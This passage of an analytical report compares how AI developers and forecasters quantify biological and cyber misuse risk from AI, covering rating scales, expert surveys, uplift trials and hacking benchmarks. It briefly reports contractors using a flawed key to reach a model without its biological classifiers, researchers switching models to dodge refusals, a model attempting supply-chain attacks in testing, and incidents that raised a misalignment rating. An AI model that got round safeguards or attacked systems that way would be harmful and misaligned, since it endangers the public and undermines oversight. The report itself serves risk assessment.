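| Others | 62 |

Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence that nobody used the platforms openly and at length to plan an attack, but weaker evidence that nobody spread a project over many innocent-looking questions, which the checking model might not have flagged.

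Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it still changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". Its reason was that finding one such gap made it more likely that there were others it didn't know about. Invented numbers show why this can matter more than the gap itself. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.01% if the safeguards work and 1% if they have a serious hole:

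risk with a 1% chance of a hole = 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.02%

risk with a 10% chance of a hole = 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.11%

The estimate rises more than fivefold even though nobody has found any misuse. A jailbreak forecast leaves out this kind of uncertainty because it assumes the classifiers are running.

A few contractors also exploited a flaw in the contractor platforms to obtain a key that let them use other models. One was Mythos Preview, which they could use without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic blocked this access on the day it confirmed the problem. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low.

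### Odds for new weapons

Anthropic separately assesses the risk from weapons more dangerous than any known today. In February it rated this risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. Mowshowitz reports that the August report includes rough odds for three stages. The bottom rows of the table show the results of multiplying those odds.

| Stage | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A given group attempts to make such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
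| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one group | 0.0005% | 0.2% |
| All three, for ten groups | 0.005% | 2% |

The totals Mowshowitz quotes run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. The high end is 0.2% a year. Both totals match the stages exactly if ten groups are capable of trying, so Anthropic probably assumed about that number. Taking the geometric midpoint of each stage's range gives about 1 in 1,000 per decade.

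Anthropic expects such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, and its February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Using $160 trillion as a rough figure for the damage, these odds imply an expected loss of $800 million a year at the low end and $320 billion at the high end. A reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell which figure is closer to Anthropic's view.

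Mowshowitz thinks the odds are too low, because states have run weapons programmes before and pathogens have escaped by accident. He also argues that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. Unless the odds are given for a particular level of AI help and particular safeguards, they do not estimate residual risk.

Whether a model could contribute to such a weapon is itself a matter of judgement. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to use the model to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their answers contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided in advance that 1.8 or more would rule out the danger. In a separate trial on new biological methods, some results concerned some of the experts, but none concerned all of them.

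Anthropic had to make the same judgement about Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. It treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but decided that the model does not cross the threshold for new ones. The company gives Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners, and offers the public Claude Fable 5, the same model with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz thinks the test results showed considerable uplift, and that Anthropic shifted its standard by stressing the model's weak strategic judgement, but he credits the company with strict biological safeguards.

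Anthropic also changed the threshold in May 2026. The Next Web reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" makers of new weapons, and the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a reader who sees that no model has crossed the threshold needs to know that it changed.

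### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns levels such as "High" and "Critical" to a model's abilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a number of attacks or an amount of damage.

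GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level, according to its system card (OpenAI, 2026). Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. The higher level means that, without safeguards, Astra could do more harm than those models. It doesn't show whether the released product is more or less risky than before, because OpenAI also changed the safeguards.

OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly safer" than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk situations. That comparison does not show whether the remaining risk is lower. If an older model gave harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests and a new one to 1%, the new model would be safer per request. But if each harmful answer became twice as useful to an attacker, the expected harm would stay the same.

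Developers may also assign a risk level as a precaution, without a demonstrated ability. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice. In cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model. Readers who take every High or Critical rating as proof of ability will overestimate some models.

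Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly defines "critical capability levels" as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the April 2026 version, describes the levels in much the same way. Google also uses a lower alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it for cybersecurity but did not reach the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

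To analyze Gemini 3 Pro's cyber risk, Google DeepMind worked with specialists to estimate the cost of each step in several past attacks, then considered how far AI could reduce those costs. If an attack has three steps that cost $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000, an AI that halves the cost of the second step lowers the total from $100,000 to $85,000. To estimate the added harm, Google DeepMind would also need to know how many more people would attack at the lower price and how often they would succeed.

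Companies also base their biological ratings on different tests. The research institute Epoch AI found that multiple-choice and similar automatically graded tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model documents it reviewed. These tests are the easiest to compare between companies, but they measure knowledge more than the ability to carry out an attack.

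| Company and danger | What the rating describes | Includes safeguards? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known biological and chemical weapons | Contribution to catastrophic risk | Yes | "Low", revised from "very low" |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | A model's abilities | No | Critical, for GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | A model's abilities | No | High, for ChatGPT agent |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | A model's abilities | No | Above the alert threshold and below the critical level, for Gemini 3.1 Pro |

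Anthropic's "Low" and OpenAI's "Critical" are therefore on different scales. A very capable model with strong safeguards could receive both ratings.

Anthropic has no rating for cyberattacks that could go in the table. Its February report covered sabotage by AI models, automated research and the two kinds of weapon, and Mowshowitz notes that the August report also leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest cyber abilities of any models it has released. It publishes cases of cyber misuse separately, as in its September report (Anthropic, 2026), but these include only the cases it detected and don't estimate the total risk.

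### Words or numbers

Anthropic (2026) described Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk" when it introduced them. A company has good reasons to hesitate before putting a probability on its conclusion about risk. Most of the inputs would be guesses, but a figure such as 0.03% would look like a measurement. People might also quote it without its assumptions, as they already do with survey medians.

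Companies also have to keep some of the evidence secret. A company that published a separate probability for each way to bypass its safeguards would show attackers which one to try first. Anthropic redacted parts of its February report for public safety, including details of how it vets exempt customers.

Neither reason prevents a company from giving a range for the total. A range such as "between 1 in 50 and 1 in 20,000 per decade" does not look precise and gives an attacker nothing to use. A company could also keep its verbal ratings and define them, for example by using "very low" only for a yearly probability under 1 in 10,000. It could show the more sensitive calculations to outside reviewers.

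Without such definitions, disagreements are hard to resolve. Mowshowitz notes that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium". He is inclined to call the risk from misaligned AI "medium", while Anthropic calls it "low". Their probability estimates may differ by a factor of ten, or they may be using different words for the same probability.

Changes in a rating are just as hard to interpret. In August, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Anthropic changed the rating because it had become less certain, and the change could represent a small increase in risk or a very large one.

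Outside reviewers can still examine the reasoning behind a verbal rating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's "very low" rating for automated research with access to some non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. But a reviewer who finds the evidence too weak for "very low" cannot show how far the rating should move.

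Verbal ratings can't be scored against events, as their critics also point out, but a probability of catastrophe would be almost as hard to score, for the same reason as the epidemic panel's forecasts. The argument for numbers is much stronger for quantities that change from month to month, such as the number of days with a public jailbreak, the time taken to fix private jailbreaks and the number of people with unfiltered access.

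Anthropic has published some of these figures, and they have been more informative than its verdicts on remaining risk. The exemptions it listed in February, excluding those for its government product, covered at most about 10,000 people and a few hundred others. The contractors added around 50,000 more, so the true number may have been about six times the published one.

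## Comparing the estimates on a common scale

A verbal rating such as Anthropic's "low" cannot be placed on a numerical scale, but most of the other estimates can be converted to a common one. The table lists them, including the ransomware model that Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI describe in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. A blank cell means there is no published figure.

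| Estimate and event | Period | Baseline | With AI | With mitigations | Method | People asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% | 1.25% or 1.5% | 0.4% | Survey | 46 experts |
| The institute's follow-up: at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | 0.3%, later 0.2% | 0.7% or 1.3% | | Survey | 77, later 65 |
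| The institute's 2022 tournament: engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 0.8% (superforecasters), 3% (biorisk experts) | | | Survey | 89 superforecasters, 14 biorisk experts |
| Righetti: epidemic started by one to five people, over 10,000 deaths | One year | 0.15% | 1.0% | | Six-input model | Author's own values |
| Righetti's reviewers: same event | One year | 0.1% | 0.6% | | Review of his model | 11 |
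| Halstead and Righetti: worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | 2026 | 12% (experts), 5% (superforecasters) | 41%, 15% | | Survey | 8 experts, 13 superforecasters |
| Same survey: damage from all data-damaging worms | 2026 | $15 billion, $10 billion | $67 billion, $33 billion | | Survey | Same |
| Murray and colleagues: ransomware against small firms | One year | $104 million | $258 million | | Model of attack steps | Language model's values |
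| Forecasting Research Institute: losses reported to the FBI | 2031 | $46 billion (slow AI progress) | $70 billion (rapid progress) | | Survey | AI experts |
| Anterola and colleagues: all cybercrime | One year | $500 billion | $568 billion | $539 billion (filters), $500.3 billion (vetted users) | Multiplication | Authors' own values |

The worm survey has blank cells because its respondents disagreed too much about mitigations to give a single figure.

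### From probabilities to deaths

The epidemic panel forecast a probability, whereas Righetti also estimated deaths. Dividing the deaths that AI adds in his model by the probability it adds gives a rate for converting one into the other:

added deaths = 14,000 − 2,000 = 12,000 a year

added probability = 1.0% − 0.15% = 0.85 points

deaths per epidemic = 12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million

This is below Righetti's stated average of 2.5 million because his published totals are medians.

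With both packages of mitigations in place, the panel's median estimate is 0.1 percentage points above its baseline. If an epidemic kills 1.4 million people, AI would still add about 1,400 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 1.4 million). An epidemic counts only if it kills more than 100,000 people, so a 0.1-point increase implies at least 100 expected deaths a year. The next table shows how this estimate changes with the assumed death toll.

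| Assumed toll | Deaths per epidemic | Added deaths per year | Value at $8.75 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum that counts | 100,000 | 100 | $0.9 billion |
| Ratio of Righetti's published results | 1.4 million | 1,400 | $12 billion |
| Righetti's stated average | 2.5 million | 2,500 | $22 billion |
| Righetti's scenario with a more dangerous virus | 10 million | 10,000 | $88 billion |
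| Toll implied by the 2022 tournament | 27 million | 27,000 | $240 billion |

The last row comes from the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 0.01% a year. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so this extreme event alone contributes about 82,000 expected deaths a year. If the chance of any large human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year, such an epidemic must kill at least 27 million people on average.

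That calculation combines answers from two groups, given more than two years apart. Righetti also reports evidence against such a high average. In a forecasting survey, respondents (especially the specialists) thought human-caused epidemics with over 100 million deaths were far less likely than the record of natural epidemics suggests. The 1,400 is therefore a reasonable middle figure, but it leaves out most of the contribution from the worst cases.

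The difference in thresholds has little effect on the comparison. Righetti counts epidemics with over 10,000 deaths, while the panel counts only those with over 100,000. His 90% range for the toll runs from 100,000 to 10 million, so only about 5% of his epidemics would be too small for the panel to count. Excluding them would raise the average toll by about 5%. The correction would be larger if small epidemics were more common than his range implies.

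The 0.1-percentage-point increase is just as uncertain. If compulsory DNA screening also lowered the baseline to 0.2%, every figure in the table would double. The total remaining risk, including the part unrelated to AI, is 0.4%. That gives 5,600 deaths a year at 1.4 million per epidemic, or 400 at the minimum of 100,000 per epidemic.

The conversion also assumes that mitigations don't change the average death toll of an epidemic. But some of Righetti's reviewers expected trained biologists to cause more deaths per attack than novices. If they're right, and safeguards mostly stop novices, the epidemics that still happened might be deadlier than average.

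### From deaths to dollars

The dollar values above use Righetti's figure of $8.75 million per death. At his alternative of $3 million, the 1,400 deaths a year come to $4.2 billion, and the minimum of 100 deaths comes to $0.3 billion.

Anterola and colleagues prefer to count casualties in biology, partly because converting them to dollars adds another number for people to dispute. Righetti's conclusion depends on such a number. He writes that his main AI scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he gives as $100 billion, but the scenario's 12,000 added deaths reach that level only if each is valued at $8.3 million or more. His reviewers' median of 6,000 added deaths comes to about $53 billion, which would fall short.

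With deaths converted at $8.75 million, the harm that AI adds each year compares as follows.

| Estimate | Added without mitigations | Added with mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic panel, influenza scenario, 1.4 million deaths per epidemic | $116 billion | $12 billion |
| Same, 100,000 deaths per epidemic | $8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Righetti | $105 billion | |
| Righetti's reviewers | $53 billion | |
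| Worm survey, experts | $52 billion | |
| Worm survey, superforecasters | $23 billion | |
| Halstead and Righetti's worm model | $1 billion to $10 billion | |
| Ransomware against small firms | $0.15 billion | |
| All cybercrime, public access to one model | $68 billion | $39 billion (filters), $0.3 billion (vetted users) |

The panel's $12 billion falls between the two cyber figures with mitigations, but the panel assumed industry-wide measures, whereas Anterola and colleagues consider one developer's choice of release. The table is therefore not evidence that safety filters work less well in cybersecurity than in biology.

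The dollar figures also measure different things. Most of the cyber figures are money that victims lose or spend. The dollar value assigned to a death is based on what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, and no insurer or government would be billed for it.

A yearly average also doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. With filters, AI would add about $39 billion of cybercrime nearly every year, mostly through small thefts. The panel's remaining 0.1 percentage points are a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that costs about $12 trillion at the same value per death. There is a 99% chance that this added risk causes no epidemic over ten years. Laws such as California's SB-53 concern single incidents, so the epidemic risk is more relevant to them even though its average yearly cost is lower.

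For worms, the yearly total can also be calculated by multiplying the rise in probability by a range of damage per event. The experts' estimated chance of a $10 billion worm rises by 29 percentage points. Halstead and Righetti assume that such a worm costs $10 billion to $100 billion, so the added damage is $3 billion to $29 billion a year. The superforecasters' 10-point rise gives $1 billion to $10 billion, which matches the worm model. Each range is lower than the total the same group gave when asked about damage directly, though the top of the experts' range exceeds the superforecasters' direct total.

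### Separating disagreement from differences in subject

The panel's baseline of 0.3% is twice Righetti's 0.15%, but the panel included laboratory accidents, states and large groups. Suppose its members agreed with him exactly about attacks by one to five people:

attacks by one to five people, over 100,000 deaths = 0.15% × 95% ≈ 0.14%

every other human cause = 0.3% − 0.14% = 0.16%

Accidents, states and larger groups plausibly make up about half the risk, so the two baselines are compatible. The AI scenarios seem equally compatible. If AI raised only the first part, to about 1.0%, the total would be 1.16%, close to the panel's 1.25%.

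However, that match is misleading because the two scenarios assume very different AI. The panel supposed that half of all non-experts could make influenza virus. In Righetti's scenario, only 11% of science graduates and 1% of people without a relevant degree could make a virus of that complexity. Putting the panel's assumption into his formula, with his other AI inputs unchanged, gives:

science graduates = 20 million × 50% × 26% × 0.06 per million × 20% ≈ 3.1%

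everyone else = 200 million × 50% × 26% × 0.02 per million × 20% ≈ 10.4%

biology doctorates = 0.24%, as before

Together these imply about a 13% annual chance of at least one epidemic, ten times the panel's figure. If the 50% applied only to science graduates, it would still be about 3.5%. So when the assumed ability is the same, the estimates from the panel and Righetti's model differ by a factor of roughly three to ten, even though their headline figures are similar.

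The panel members may have thought that far fewer people would try, or that police and suppliers would stop more of them. Righetti might also change his inputs for such an extreme scenario, since half the population would be less exceptional than the few novices who can make a virus today.

The follow-up survey also suggests a weaker link between laboratory skill and risk than Righetti's model does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to suppose that a future trial found a 25% success rate among novices with language models, against 5% without. Their median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, or 0.02 points for each added point of laboratory success, compared with about 0.09 in Righetti's model. Part of this gap arises because the two figures concern different tasks, and completing the trial's three core tasks is easier than making influenza virus.

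The largest gap between two estimates for similar crimes is in ransomware. These are the baselines for small firms:

| | Murray and colleagues | Anterola and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 500,000 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 20% | 3.1 |
| Loss per success | $815,000 | $550,000 | 0.67 |
| Yearly loss | $104 million | $55 billion | about 530 |

Murray and colleagues model only attacks in which skilled groups break into small firms through flaws in public web applications. Their $55 billion estimate should therefore be lower than total ransomware losses, but ransom payments suggest that those losses are only about $4 billion a year. Even if small firms bore all of them, the estimate would be about 14 times too high. Most of that error probably comes from their estimate of the number of attempts.

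The difference in years matters less for the forecasts with AI, because each one assumes a fixed level of AI ability. Halstead and Righetti asked about 2026 only to give respondents a definite year. A forecast for 2028 would differ mainly if defences changed in the meantime.

### Multiples and levels

Researchers sometimes suggest reporting the factor by which AI multiplies a risk, since people who disagree about the starting level may still agree on that factor. The published medians give the following factors.

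| Estimate | Assumed AI ability | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic panel | Matches the best team of virologists on a written test | 5 |
| Epidemic panel | Half of non-experts can make influenza virus | 4.2 |
| Follow-up survey | 25% of novices complete the core laboratory tasks | 2.3 |
| Follow-up survey | 50% of novices complete them | 4.3 |
| Righetti | Ten more science graduates in every 100 can make a virus | 6.7 |
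| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 6 |
| The six specialists among them | Same | 3 |
| Worm survey, chance of a $10 billion worm | A quarter of moderately skilled hackers can build elite tools | 3 to 3.5 |
| Worm survey, yearly damage | Same | 3.3 to 4.5 |
| Ransomware against small firms | AI of late 2025 | 2.5 |
| All cybercrime | Public access to a model like Mythos Preview | 1.14 |

For worms, the multiples agree more closely than the levels. Respondents' baselines for yearly damage are far above the historical average, but the multiples all lie between 3 and 4.5.

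In biology, the multiples agree no more closely than the baselines. The yearly baselines range from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the multiples also differ by a factor of about three. These are group medians, and individual baselines vary far more. Researchers would need to calculate the multiple for each person to learn whether individuals agree more on it than on the baseline.

The agreement between studies also means less than it appears to, because they assume very different AI abilities. Righetti's formula gives a multiple of about seven for his own scenario but about 80 for the panel's influenza scenario, where the panel's answer was 4.2. Respondents may think any alarming news about AI makes a disaster "several times" more likely. If so, the similar multiples reflect how people answer such questions more than they reflect AI's effect on risk.

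A multiple also depends on how much of the baseline AI does not affect. If half of the panel's 0.3% came from accidents and states that AI did not affect, the other half would have to rise from 0.15% to 1.1% to bring the total to 1.25%. The multiple would then be 7.3 for the affected part, compared with 4.2 for the whole. The multiple of 1.14 for all cybercrime is low partly for this reason, since the $500 billion includes much fraud and defence spending that the estimate treats as unaffected by AI.

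### How independent the numbers are

The studies come from a small circle of researchers. Luca Righetti wrote the bioterrorism report, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists him as one of the panel study's 13 authors. He co-wrote the worm report and the $500 billion estimate of cybercrime with John Halstead, who helped edit the bioterrorism report. The institute conducted both epidemic surveys, helped run the worm survey and recommended five of Righetti's 11 reviewers.

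The contributors to SaferAI's work also overlap with this group. Murray and colleagues, in their paper on method, thank Halstead, Righetti and Kamile Lukosiute, who was lead author on the cybercrime estimate, among their advisers and reviewers. Halstead and Righetti thank Omer Nevo, a co-author of SaferAI's cyber models, for help with the worm report.

Researchers in a new field often review one another's work, which can remove mistakes. Righetti also tried to get independent opinions by inviting specialists whose published work showed different viewpoints, although all his reviewers read his reasoning before giving their opinions.

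Some of the studies also use one another's numbers. Righetti compared his death toll with answers from the panel's survey, though he describes this as validation, not independent evidence. Anterola and colleagues take their baseline from Lukosiute and colleagues, so any error in it carries over proportionally. One of their calculations also uses SaferAI's stage probabilities, so the similarity between the two models there does not confirm either one.

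Even researchers who had never met would probably make similar errors in biology, because they would all start from the same nearly empty record of attacks. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such overlap matters. If n estimates are equally accurate and each pair has errors with correlation r, their average is as informative as this many independent estimates:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

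The first table has four yearly biological estimates, from the panel, the follow-up, Righetti and his reviewers. If the correlation between them is 0.5, together they carry as much information as 1.6 independent estimates. If it is 0.8, they carry as much as about 1.2. At 0.5, adding a hundred more studies of the same kind would still leave the total below two. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is hard to believe it is close to zero.

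### When to average

Averaging makes most sense when the estimates concern the same event, period and conditions, and their errors are likely to cancel at least partly. The institute's two surveys come closest to this. They asked different panels about nearly the same event in 2028, and both included a scenario in which half of a group of novices succeeded at laboratory work. Averaging the surveys' estimates for that scenario, 1.25% and 1.3%, is reasonable, although the two laboratory tests were not identical.

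Averaging the panel's 0.3% with Righetti's 0.15% would be a mistake, because the panel estimated the risk from all human causes, while Righetti estimated the risk from lone attackers and small groups, which falls almost entirely within it. The average, 0.225%, would not be an estimate of either risk. The two figures are more useful as a check on each other, since anyone who puts the risk from lone attackers and small groups well above the risk from all human causes has made an error.

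Averaging Righetti's estimate with his reviewers' at least combines estimates of the same thing. But treating the 12 estimates as independent would count his reasoning 12 times. A reader who trusts the reviewers more than Righetti could use only the reviewers' median.

The choice of average matters most when individual answers are far apart. Take one forecaster from each end of the follow-up survey, at 0.005% and 1%:

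arithmetic mean = (0.005% + 1%) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.5%

geometric mean = √(0.005% × 1%) ≈ 0.07%

At 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, the arithmetic mean of the two forecasts gives about 7,000 expected deaths a year and the geometric mean about 1,000. The arithmetic mean is appropriate if each forecaster is equally likely to be right, because a 50% chance that the risk is 1% already contributes 0.5% to the expected risk. The geometric mean is more suitable if one forecaster is probably too high by about the same factor as the other is too low. With so little evidence about which assumption is true, it is better to publish both means.

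SaferAI's method follows the first approach, simulating one expert at a time and giving every expert equal weight. Murray and colleagues call averaging the experts' most likely values statistically unsound. If two experts think losses of $10 million and $30 million are most likely, but the chance of much larger losses raises their means to $40 million and $60 million, the pooled mean is $50 million. Averaging the most likely values would give only $20 million.

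Discussion also complicates the comparison by narrowing the range of answers, as it did in the follow-up survey. The later answers are based on more information, so they are better for a central estimate, but the first-round answers better reflect how uncertain the experts were.

An estimate with a known fault should not go into an average. Halstead and Righetti judged their survey's totals for baseline worm damage implausible, and averaging those totals with the much lower historical figure would have kept much of the error.

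Estimates of separate harms should be added. In Anterola and colleagues' model, the two most capable levels of attacker contribute only $0.25 billion of the $68 billion, so that total includes very little of the damage from a major worm. The worm estimates assume open weights, and under the same assumption Anterola and colleagues' model gives $136 billion of added cybercrime a year. Adding the worm model's $1 billion to $10 billion brings the total to between $137 billion and $146 billion a year. This sum is rough because the worm figures include lost production and the cybercrime figures do not.

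## Checking the estimates against events of 2025 and 2026

Some of the forecasts and inputs behind these totals can now be checked against events. AI matched expert virologists on a written test years earlier than most of the epidemic panel expected, but language models helped novices in the laboratory less than forecasters expected. In cybersecurity, AI models now complete simulated attacks that no model could complete at the start of 2026. The data on losses are too coarse to show how much harm these capabilities have caused.

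### The virology test

Most of the epidemic panel expected AI to match the best team of virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute thinks AI had probably also passed another test on its list, which requires long written answers about biological threats.

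Most of the panel's forecasts were off by at least five years. o3's score doesn't show that the panel was right to put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if AI passed the test, because o3 would have earned the same score whether the true risk was 0.3% or 1.5%.

The early result may make the 1.5% less relevant. Someone who expected AI to match the virologists in 2032 probably pictured a system that could also run long projects by itself and perhaps control laboratory equipment. The o3 model reached the score without being that capable in other ways. If the forecaster's worry came mainly from those other abilities, her 1.5% estimate applies to a later kind of AI.

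The panel's miss is still a good reason to distrust its dates for other abilities, such as enabling half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Laboratory trials are better evidence of that ability than written tests are.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the Active Site trial that forecasters had tried to predict. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

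| Result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The forecasters' median for the group with language models was 27%, which would have meant about 21 successes instead of the four observed. They also overestimated the other group's success rate, so the trial is much stronger evidence against their success rates than against the ratio between them. Their medians implied that language models would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial's 95% interval for that multiple runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data do not rule out 2.25.

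Hong and colleagues calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, because far fewer people succeeded than they had planned for. In a further analysis designed after seeing the results, they pooled all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that language models multiply success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step in the group with language models than in the other group.

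Righetti's model shows what an effect of that size would mean for the risk of an epidemic. Its yearly probability is proportional to laboratory success if everything else stays the same:

yearly chance = 0.16% × 1.42 ≈ 0.23%

The ends of the interval give 0.12% and 0.42%, both well below the 1% in Righetti's main AI scenario, which assumes that AI raises the success rate of science graduates by 10 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the trial's two groups runs from −10 to +7 points. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably raised success rates by less than his scenario assumes, although his hypothetical trial used different tasks and participants. Righetti is a senior author on the Active Site trial.

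Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would, and the researchers simplified some tasks. But participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Their use varied widely, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because later models and more practised users could do better.

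Language models help novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to the models raised novices' accuracy across a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. The study's headline multiple of 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio, because the accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.4.

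Even that is more than twice the pooled laboratory estimate. A forecaster who assumed that practical success would rise in line with test scores would have greatly overestimated the benefit. One exception in the computer-based study was long virology questions, on which novices scored 0.582 without language models and 0.534 with them. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so finding information was no longer the hard part.

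### Disclosed biological misuse

Trials cannot show whether anyone wants to misuse a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Who used Claude | Number of people | What the biological safeguards did |
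|---|---|---|
| A platform for life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions | Dozens | Blocked the requests that led to the investigation |
| A researcher working on bird flu | One | Limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| A reseller whose customers included someone drafting a grant application on poxviruses | More than a dozen customers, one of them in this case | Did not block the application |
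| A researcher studying venoms in a state-supported programme | One | Mostly did not block the work |
| A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | One | Mostly did not block the work |

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These cases are of little use for checking Righetti's estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. He counts lone attackers and groups of up to five who want to cause an epidemic, whereas the cases involve working scientists, several of them in state-backed programmes. The cases are more relevant to the panel's estimate, which covers states and probably accidents too. But even for that estimate, the number of cases cannot be used as a rate, because it includes only activity that one company detected and chose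 to publish.

The cases are more useful for judging assumptions about safeguards. Anthropic designed its main biological filter to keep novices from recreating known weapons, so most of the work on venoms and toxins passed through it. An estimate that applies one percentage reduction to all biological misuse would not reflect this.

In the first case, the platform's developers also switched to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and they regained access to Claude within days of a ban. Anthropic's filter reduced Claude's contribution in that case, but the researchers could still get help elsewhere.

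### Cyber benchmarks

SaferAI's highest level of AI was a system that had mastered two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, which were far from solved in late 2025. Newer tests of similar skills suggest that the best models are now close to that level or past it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, gives these average success rates on separate tasks.

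| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

If an attack needed all three skills and passed each step at these rates, it would succeed overall 41% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% with GPT-6 Astra. Perfect scores on the other two skills would bring only a modest improvement, because almost half of the attacks would still fail at evasion. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

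A perfect score can also exaggerate a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the benchmark supplies the flaws, their patches and debugging tools, and combines what the model achieves over five attempts. OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws.

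SaferAI's "mastered both benchmarks" column therefore describes late 2026 better than its column for the AI of late 2025 does, but only for attackers who can use the best models without safeguards. For the "mastered both benchmarks" column, SaferAI's inputs imply losses of $590 million a year from ransomware against small firms. The test scores do not show whether losses have risen to that level.

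### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, called a cyber range. The table combines results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, The Decoder, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
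|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small corporate network) | GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 |
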